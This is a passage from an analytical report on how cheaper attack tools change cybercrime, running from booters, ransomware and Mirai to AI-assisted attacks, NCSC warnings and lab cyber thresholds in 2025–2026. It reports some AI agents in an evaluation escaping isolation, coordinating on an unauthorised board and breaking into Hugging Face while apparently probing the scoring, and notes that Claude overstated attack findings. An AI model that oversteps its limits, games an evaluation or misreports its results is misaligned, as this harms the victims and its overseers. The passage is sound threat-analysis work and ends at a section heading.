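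The collapse of Blackhole suggests that renting a tool doesn't remove the need for skill, because all the customers still depended on one skilled supplier. It is weaker evidence about the number of attacks. Security companies could see which kits criminals were using, but when a kit disappears and its customers switch to email, the number of attacks may not fall at all.

Exploit kits eventually lost most of their importance, probably in large part because browser makers introduced automatic updates and dropped Java and Flash, two add-ons whose flaws the kits had relied on. This fits the work-averse attacker model, in which an exploit earns less as people update their machines.

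### Ransomware: more victims, flat income

Ransomware as a service divides the work between specialists. One group writes the software and often runs a website for publishing stolen data. Other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and usually keep most of the ransom. An affiliate doesn't need to know how to write ransomware, but still has to get into the victim's network or pay someone for access.

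Ransom payments grew substantially. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found about $2.1 billion in payments over those three years, compared with $2.4 billion in the previous nine, in reports that American banks and other financial firms filed with the US Treasury. The next table adds worldwide estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, and the payment rates for earlier years from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

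| Year | Incidents in US reports | Payments in US reports | Payments traced worldwide | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | – | – | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | – | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million | 28% |

In 2025, the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50%, but their income hardly changed. Chainalysis expects its estimate of that income to reach $900 million or more as it identifies further payments, but income per claimed victim still fell by roughly a third. The founder of eCrime.ch, which counts the claims, told Chainalysis that "attackers are working harder for diminishing returns".

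The gap has persisted. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of the cases it handled that quarter ended without a payment.

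Part of the gap comes from how victims are counted. Gangs publish names largely to pressure victims who haven't paid, and some repost old victims or copy names from other gangs. The American figures have the opposite bias, because only 176 of the 7,395 reports that FinCEN received concern victims who paid nothing. If victims became less willing to pay, the published lists would grow and the payment records would shrink, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

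A single campaign can also distort the count. In the first quarter of 2026, gangs listed 7.1% fewer victims than a year earlier. But Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) points out that the gang Cl0p had posted about 390 victims in one burst in early 2025. Excluding Cl0p's victims, the number rose by 5.3%.

Estimates of how many victims pay also differ. Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about the same as in recent years. The surveys and traced payments cover different victims. Many gangs now only steal data and threaten to publish it, and a company that can still use its computers has less reason to pay.

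Cheap tools probably made it easier to start a ransomware gang. According to Pogorelec, 117 ransomware brands claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. However, a new brand doesn't always mean new criminals, since affiliates move between gangs when police disrupt one of them.

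Those police operations seem to have reduced the gangs' income more than the number of attacks. After American and British authorities disrupted two leading gangs, ALPHV and LockBit, in the winter of 2023–24, payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third in 2024, but the number of incidents fell by only 2%. Other changes also affected the market. Bitcoin, which accounted for 97% of the reported transactions, gave gangs a practical way to collect money from strangers abroad. Companies improved their backups, and regulators discouraged payment.

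The best example of a measured fall in cost is the average price of access to a victim's network, which fell 69% between early 2023 and early 2026, from $1,427 to $439. Claimed attacks rose during part of that period, as one would expect if access had been a bottleneck. But the criminals who sell access received only about $14 million in traceable payments in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in, so free access would have added little to the gangs' profits. The average price also combines access of different quality. Sellers offered a lot of cheap access that was hard to use, while full control of a large company's network remained expensive.

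### Cheaper attacks that earn less

Gangs have also reduced the labour an attack takes by leaving out a step. Coveware describes how a gang called Silent Ransom Group largely gave up encrypting victims' data, which is labour-intensive, and relied on threats to publish what it had stolen. This gives the gang less leverage because the victim's business keeps running. Leaked chats from the gang also exposed victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware expects that some gangs may go back to disrupting their victims' operations.

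Cl0p has used the same approach on a larger scale. It buys a zero-day exploit for software that many companies use, steals data from as many of them as possible and demands money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid after the first such campaign, in 2021. The exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars and affected more than 100 organisations, so Cl0p probably made tens of millions. By its fifth campaign, in late 2025, this kind of extortion was bringing in less because victims had learned that paying gained them little.

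These cases suggest that a lower cost per attack does not necessarily lead to more harm. A cheaper version of an attack may do less damage, and victims can make it less profitable by refusing to pay, even without a technical defence.

Ransom payments are also a poor measure of severity, because harm can grow while criminals' income stays flat. In 2025, an attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted production in several countries and caused about $2.5 billion in economic damage, roughly three times the ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Sophos reports that the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose by 11%, to $1.7 million.

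### Most of the supply chain was not for sale

Booters and ransomware services are famous because they succeeded, so looking only at them may exaggerate how much of cybercrime became a commodity. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) looked at the market more broadly. It compared what was on sale in eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017 with thirteen components that common criminal businesses need. The data included 44,000 relevant listings and more than 564,000 transactions.

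They found no offers for three of the components. One was customer service, which ransomware gangs need because inexperienced victims may not know how to pay. Most other components were available only in certain varieties. In the malware category, for example, ransomware dominated and little else matched what criminals were likely to want.

Sales were also small. Criminals bought at least $8 million worth of components from each other over the whole period. The researchers used customer feedback as a stand-in for sales, and about 91% of the feedback on components was for "cash-out" products, such as stolen card details. Malware, exploits, remote-control tools and networks of hijacked computers together received about 2%. Excluding cash-out products, average monthly revenue rose from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017.

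By contrast, the FBI estimated that ransomware made more than $1 billion in 2016. If anyone could have assembled a ransomware business from parts, profits like these should have attracted many new criminals, and sales of the parts should have soared. Van Wegberg and colleagues saw no such growth and concluded that important parts of the business were still hard to outsource.

Their explanation comes from the economics of ordinary firms. Firms tend to buy a component when many sellers offer interchangeable versions, and to make their own when it has to fit one particular job. Booters are much alike, so they are easy to sell. Highly customised malware is harder to sell to strangers, and so is a service that requires criminals to keep working together after the sale.

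The researchers acknowledge that the study missed much of the trade in booters and ransomware services, which took place elsewhere because anonymous markets suit one-off purchases but not subscriptions or profit-sharing schemes. The total criminal market was therefore larger than these figures suggest. Still, some components were missing from the markets studied, which shows that an attacker who could buy some parts of an attack cheaply might be unable to buy others at all.

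### When a secret exploit becomes public

An exploit can suddenly become easy to obtain if the flaw it uses is disclosed. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used data from customers of Symantec's security software to identify 18 zero-day attacks, 11 of which had previously gone unnoticed. The Register (2012) reported that these attacks lasted 312 days on average. After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks using it increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

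That factor is the largest increase in a small sample, and it partly reflects how rarely attackers use an exploit while it is secret. If a group attacks three computers before disclosure (an invented number), a 100,000-fold increase means 300,000 attacks. Harm probably rises by much less, because the group may have chosen three especially valuable targets and because disclosure lets the software's maker and users fix the flaw. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that the number of attacks can rise greatly once attackers no longer have to find a flaw themselves.

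The most damaging example began in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Until then, few attackers had anything comparable. In May, WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world within hours, disrupting hospitals across England. NotPetya followed in June and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate.

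In this case the severity of attacks rose as well as their number. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread by themselves, so each could cause damage far beyond its first victims. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, not amateurs who had suddenly acquired a powerful tool. The leak probably saved these states work, and may have given North Korea an ability it would otherwise have lacked. It also gave a powerful exploit to attackers willing to use it far less selectively than the agency that built it.

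Microsoft had released a fix in March, about two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya could also spread from an outdated machine to updated ones on the same network, so installing the fix on most machines was not always enough.

### Mirai and its copies

Mirai was a program that took over poorly secured cameras, routers and similar devices and used them for denial-of-service attacks. In September 2016, its creators used it against the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, in one of the largest such attacks recorded by then. At the end of that month, one of them published the source code. Anyone with modest skills could then build a similar network of devices without writing the software.

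Many people did. Three weeks later, attackers used a Mirai network against Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and other major sites hard to reach for much of a day. One of the attackers, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty. The group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline, much as a booter's customer might do to a rival player. The consequences were far more serious because so many companies depended on Dyn.

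Publishing Mirai's code clearly increased the number of attackers. Its effect on the size of the largest attacks is less clear, because the attack on Krebs came before the release, and the copies competed for the same vulnerable devices, which limited how many each could control. But later developers built on the code, and networks descended from Mirai were still setting records for attack size in 2025.

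Besides cheap software, the attacks depended on millions of devices that manufacturers had sold with weak default passwords, which many owners never changed. The same code would have done much less harm a decade earlier, when there were fewer such devices.

### Testing tools that criminals adopted

Some widely available attack tools were meant for defenders. Metasploit, free since 2003, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product launched in 2012, let security professionals imitate intruders and find weaknesses in their clients' networks. Criminals adopted both, often using pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. State-backed hackers, including the group behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign, adopted them too.

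The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. Total attacks didn't necessarily rise as much. Skilled groups already had their own tools, and some may have switched to Cobalt Strike to avoid maintaining them and to be harder to tell apart from other intruders. The product could also give less skilled ransomware affiliates abilities they couldn't get before. A count of attackers using a tool doesn't separate these two kinds of uplift.

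Cobalt Strike's popularity also hurt attackers, because security companies learned to recognise it. In 2024, police and private companies had 593 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies shut down within a week. Defenders continued to use both tools for their original purpose. Nobody has measured whether the benefit of finding weaknesses this way outweighed the help to criminals, so these tools are weak evidence for either side.

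### More attacks, and sometimes worse ones

Together, the cases support the prediction that cheap tools increase the number of attacks more strongly than the prediction that they make the typical attack more severe. The effect was measured more directly in some cases than in others.

| What became cheap | Who gained | Number of attacks | Severity | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented denial of service | People with little skill | Fell 20% to 40% for up to six weeks when police closed services | Mostly low | Protection services; fear of arrest |
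| Exploit kits | Criminals who couldn't write exploits | Probably rose, but no reliable total | Varied with what the customer installed | Automatic browser updates |
| Ransomware as a service | Affiliates | Claimed victims at a record high | Income flat, some very costly attacks | Backups; refusal to pay |
| Mirai's source code | Amateur attackers and developers | Many new networks of devices | A few major outages | Competition for the same devices |
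| The leaked Windows exploit | States and criminals | Rose | Extreme in two attacks | A fix that many had not installed |
| Testing tools | Criminals, states and defenders | Unclear | Unclear | Better detection |

The severity of attacks rose most where they could spread or where many companies depended on the same target. WannaCry and NotPetya spread from machine to machine, and the attack on Dyn affected companies the attackers had no interest in. In these cases, a cheap tool was dangerous because of what it could reach, and its price mainly affected how many people might try to use it.

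The booter takedowns are the best evidence on cause and effect, because researchers know exactly when supply fell and measured attacks using data from several independent sources. Even so, the effect overlapped with Christmas, which makes it harder to isolate. The other cases rely on comparisons over time, in which cheap tools, new targets and new ways to collect money all arrived together. They also overrepresent disasters, since researchers rarely study tools that became cheap and made no difference. Van Wegberg and colleagues help correct for this because they looked for all the components, including those that hardly anyone bought.

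Defences offset much of the change, but slowly and unevenly. It took years for browsers to make exploit kits unprofitable and for victims of data theft to stop paying, whereas booters recovered from police action within weeks. Smaller organisations also benefited less. Sophos found that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Criminals may start to attack these smaller organisations as costs fall.

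### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some limits on past attackers had little to do with their tools and should also apply to attackers who use AI. A model that makes ransomware attacks cheaper doesn't make victims more willing to pay. If the share of victims who refuse to pay keeps growing, AI could bring many more attacks without a matching rise in criminal income. Refusing to pay gives no protection against attackers who want to cause damage, as NotPetya's creators did.

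AI may remove other limits. Criminals have struggled to buy components that must be custom-made or that require people to keep cooperating. A capable model could make the component or do the continuing work itself, so its user would not need a seller. Ransomware groups were already experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025, according to Chainalysis. AI might therefore have a larger effect than earlier tools, which usually made one stage of an attack cheaper and left the attacker to find someone for the rest.

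Shared tools also let defenders block many attackers at once. Thousands of criminals used the same Blackhole exploits, so one browser update could protect people against all of them, and security software could be designed to detect Cobalt Strike. A model can write different code for each victim, which makes attacks harder to detect. But an update that fixes a flaw still blocks every exploit for that flaw, however the attacker wrote it.

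Which case a model resembles depends partly on how it is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban a customer or change the safeguards for everyone, so it has more control than the police had over booters. Its model could still resemble Blackhole in that all its users depend on a single supplier. An open-weight model is closer to Mirai's source code, because once people have downloaded it, they can modify it and nobody can take it back.

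AI models' hacking abilities have also been improving greatly within months, whereas the browser changes that undermined exploit kits took years. Blackhole's author had to keep finding or buying new exploits to stay in business. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws, but in 2017 many organisations took more than two months to install a fix that was already available. If that delay doesn't shrink, faster discovery of flaws will help attackers more than it did in the past.

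The comparison is weaker still outside cybersecurity. Researchers can count millions of denial-of-service attacks before and after a police operation, but there is no similar history of cheap, widely used tools for making biological weapons. A framework can't use data on booters to estimate how often biological attacks would happen if they became easier.

Some of the rise in ransomware attacks since 2025 may already be an effect of AI, so the newest figures aren't a clean baseline for judging AI's impact either. Darkweb IQ, the company that tracked the fall in the price of access, attributes the drop partly to AI-assisted tools, along with more competition and a large supply of stolen passwords.

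## What attackers have done with AI since 2025

In most of the attacks that investigators have linked to AI since 2025, AI did much of the labour using familiar methods, which is cost-lowering uplift. There is also some evidence that AI let people carry out attacks they could not have managed alone, including a few that used previously undocumented flaws. The evidence comes mainly from AI companies that monitor their own customers and governments that receive incident reports, and neither can know what the same attackers would have done without AI.

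### 832 banned accounts

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each user had done with Claude, and matched these actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that SaferAI also used. This produced 13,873 observations.

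They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have. Unlike SaferAI's formula, it doesn't multiply its parts, so an account can score well above zero without a known victim. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

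| What users sought Claude's help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Hiding malicious activity from defences | 84% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from compromised machines | 56% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Users mostly wanted help with preparation. Google's experts had estimated that building malicious tools took 36% of an average attack's resources, more than any other stage, so help there could save attackers a lot. But it's unknown how much they saved, because the study has no record of how long the work would have taken without Claude.

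Few accounts used Claude to move around inside a victim's network, but those that did had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. During the year, use of Claude shifted towards the later stages of an attack. Requests related to finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% from the first six months to the second, while those related to phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%.

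Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to that last increase. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts and no better at catching the others. Suppose there were 300 riskier accounts and 600 others in each half of the year (invented figures). If Anthropic caught a third of each group in the first half, 100 of the 300 accounts it caught would be riskier ones, or 33%. If it caught 255 riskier accounts and 200 others in the second half, the share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers. Such a lopsided improvement seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

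### Less skilled users were almost as risky

Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between users' skill and the risk they posed. If AI only saved time for people who already knew how to attack, one would expect skilled users to be much riskier than the rest. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so skill explained about 8% of the variation. Davison (2026), in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, reports that the least skilled users applied about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

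Anthropic concludes that AI can now do work inside a network for people who lack the expertise to do it themselves. That would be ceiling-raising uplift if judged by what is new to the actor, but the correlation is only indirect evidence for it. An expert who leaves most of the work to Claude may look like a beginner, and errors in judging skill would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot. An actor who used Claude for 16 techniques also may not have succeeded with all of them.

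The study has no control group either, so it can't show whether someone who wrote malware with Claude would otherwise have finished it later or given up.

Anthropic also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models or with open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers, and the study leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Google DeepMind's 12,000 recorded cases have a similar gap. Even activity on Claude can be hard to trace to the right person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who worked for a month entirely on access stolen from other customers, so the activity seemed to come from those customers.

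### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score, 100, to a group that Anthropic had already described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic says the Chinese state backed the group. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of break-ins.

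Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle have attacked five to ten times as many targets.

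In practice the gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to build the software that directed Claude and the attackers had to check its results. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

This looks like cost-lowering uplift. A well-funded state group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, and this one relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. Most of its own software only connected those tools to Claude. The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number. Guru and colleagues attribute its high score to how it linked the stages of an attack with little human involvement.

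Many security specialists were unconvinced. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and says another expert, Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that many in the industry thought AI's actual role was unclear. In comments quoted by the news site The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

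The lack of published traces is a fair criticism, because the figure of 80% to 90% comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own records. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the cases in its 2026 report. Doubts about whether a model could work so independently are less persuasive now that models have taken over whole simulated networks without human help, but those results don't confirm the percentage for 2025.

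The dispute makes little difference to which kind of uplift this was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports the experts' view that Anthropic had played down the human role and that AI tools mainly speed up attacks. Speeding up attacks that people could already carry out is also cost-lowering uplift, though less than Anthropic described.

### Attacks with newly discovered flaws

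The strongest evidence that AI has raised the ceiling comes from attackers who used it to find flaws. Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and used it successfully against at least four websites.

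In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One line of research produced several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own lab. Another produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google has stopped a campaign that used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, the first of its kind according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

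The hacktivist is the clearer example, because the exploit worked on real victims and one person did what might previously have taken a team. The students may have needed less help, since one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Some of their dozen findings may also be unusable, because Anthropic calls them only "possible" zero-days.

None of these attacks was clearly a new kind of attack. The flaws were previously unknown, but people have found and exploited such flaws for decades. AI makes this work faster and cheaper, as RUSI, a London defence think tank, points out. That lowers the cost for teams that already have specialists and raises the ceiling for people who could never have hired them.

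Anthropic concludes more broadly that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It says a hacktivist, various criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but the investigators had no comparable attackers without AI to measure against. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show that AI can help attackers this way but not how often it does.

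Other cases in the same report are mainly about speed. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian espionage operator used AI to rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them. Defenders used to set attackers back by learning to detect a tool, as they did with Cobalt Strike, and this kind of automation makes that setback smaller.

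Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The cases therefore show what attackers achieved with weaker models. Attackers who got past a stronger model's safeguards might achieve more.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in is different

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

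This is strong evidence of capability, because the agents got into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. But it doesn't measure uplift to a human attacker. Nobody had set out to break into Hugging Face, so there are no human attacker's results to compare with and without AI.

The agents also had resources few criminals could obtain. They used an unreleased model, and OpenAI paid for the computers that ran hundreds of copies at once. A criminal with the same model might not have been able to afford the attack, or might have found a cheaper way in without AI.

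AI agents can break into systems without using new methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### The rise in autumn 2026

For much of 2026, software makers fixed flaws at record rates, but governments did not see a matching rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual report. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he expected the rise because attackers could exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on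 a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun.

| Date | Source of the report | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 days of October | Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access |
| 3 November | NCSC | Many more flaws found, but no matching rise in exploitation yet |
| 24 November | NCSC | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
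| 1 December | NCSC | A major step change in what the best models can do |
| 5 December | FBI | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October |

The announcement of 24 November came in a blog post by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers used ready-made software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it originally designed for security testing. They combined it with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one such tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

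The NCSC said these tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

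That closely matches the definition of cost-lowering uplift. It also fits the NCSC's annual review, where *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

The Japanese figures suggest a much sharper increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the 830 reports in early October with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. The article says many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest.

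Newsweek reported the FBI's warning in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). State-backed hackers were attacking power companies and other infrastructure long before they had AI, so the targets alone don't show that AI has raised anyone's ceiling. The targets still matter because attacks on critical infrastructure could do far more damage than attacks on small firms.

### Whether the two British statements conflict

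In December, a week after saying that AI-assisted attacks involved nothing new, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements don't conflict, because the November one described what attackers were doing, largely with cheap or illicitly obtained models, and the December one responded to tests of OpenAI's two Astra models with their safeguards switched off. The tests were run on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range.

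Constantin reports that the fastest of those attacks took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards.

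The NCSC expects open models to reach abilities similar to those of the models it described in December during 2027. The attackers it described in November could then use such models without facing a company's safeguards.

The statements are harder to reconcile on defence. In November, the NCSC said good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. Zero Energy follows many of the same practices, but the Astra models still got in on every completed run. The range had missing updates and a setup error, so these results don't prove that good practice fails. However, practices that stop noisy attacks with cheap models may not be enough against better ones.

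In December, the NCSC advised organisations to install updates on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and said any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

### Other explanations for the rise

The timing of the recent rise in reported attacks is weak evidence by itself that AI caused it, because large increases also happened before AI agents were widely available. In the year to August 2025, before the recent rise, the number of "nationally significant" attacks that the NCSC handled rose from 89 to 204, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The number of "highly significant" ones rose by almost 50%, to 18. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* reports that the main threats behind that increase were state-backed groups from China, Iran, North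 Korea and Russia. Some of these groups may have used AI.

The rise may also reflect better detection. AI-assisted attacks are noisy for now, so defenders may notice a larger share of them than of the quieter attacks people carry out by hand. Investigators who expect to find AI may also look harder for it. On 3 November officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, yet on 24 November the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers can use AI against old weaknesses as well as newly found ones. Investigators may also have taken several weeks to recognise a pattern in incidents they had already recorded.

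New reporting duties can increase the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026. New duties are unlikely to explain much of the rise in Japan, where companies have had to report many breaches of this kind since 2022. An attack on a shared supplier could distort the Japanese count more, because hundreds of the supplier's customers might each report a breach.

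AI could also cause more attacks without directly helping attackers. Horne said developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster. Attackers can learn from each published fix where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed it. An attacker who exploits such a flaw by hand has benefited from defenders' AI, but an investigator would find no sign of AI in the attack.

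AI companies and victims hold different parts of the evidence that might settle the matter. An AI company can see how a customer used its model but may not know whether the attack succeeded. The victim knows about the damage but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model issued the commands. When police closed booter websites, researchers could compare the types of attack that booters usually sell with other types and see which fell. Japan's total combines every kind of unauthorised access, so researchers can't use it to compare attacks that AI makes cheaper with other attacks.

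## Which kind of uplift a threshold should track

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do with several models that were unusually good at hacking. Both companies acted mainly on evidence about what the models could break into. OpenAI also had evidence about cost, but gave it much less weight.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though any new model might reach its High level for cyber. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), was that its models' success on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The same document describes High as the level at which models can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, while OpenAI's own framework describes it in terms of bottlenecks to scaling.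 The document's description is closer to a ceiling threshold than to a cost threshold, so OpenAI may not have had a settled view of which kind of uplift High should track.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'".

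OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate a whole attack and work consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's tests for all these skills. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

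Consistency is the skill most closely related to cost, because every failed attempt adds to an attacker's costs. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. But on the consistency test, which gave each model three attempts at each of 34 web application flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. The difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement was much clearer on the simulated networks.

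In other tests, however, GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario in which it had to avoid setting off a network's defences, and it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI considers good results on its tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

OpenAI responded with safeguards that track each account's risk over time and make frequent users of risky functions verify their identity. It designed them around sustained campaigns rather than "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. It still trained the model to refuse requests to steal passwords. But OpenAI did not include an increase in these ordinary crimes among the severe harms it planned for, even though its framework justifies the High level by the volume of existing attacks.

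### Claude Mythos Preview, withheld without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking abilities. The main evidence was that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability is evidence of ceiling-raising uplift, but Anthropic's stated worry that broad access could "accelerate" exploitation is partly about speed. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that the model's scores on cyber tests were about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

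Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity work. It then released the next model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

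Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of that policy described a relevant capability, which Jackson and colleagues quote as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but the current thresholds don't cover cyberattacks. Anthropic was therefore more careful than its own rules required, but it could also have released the model without breaking them.

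### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

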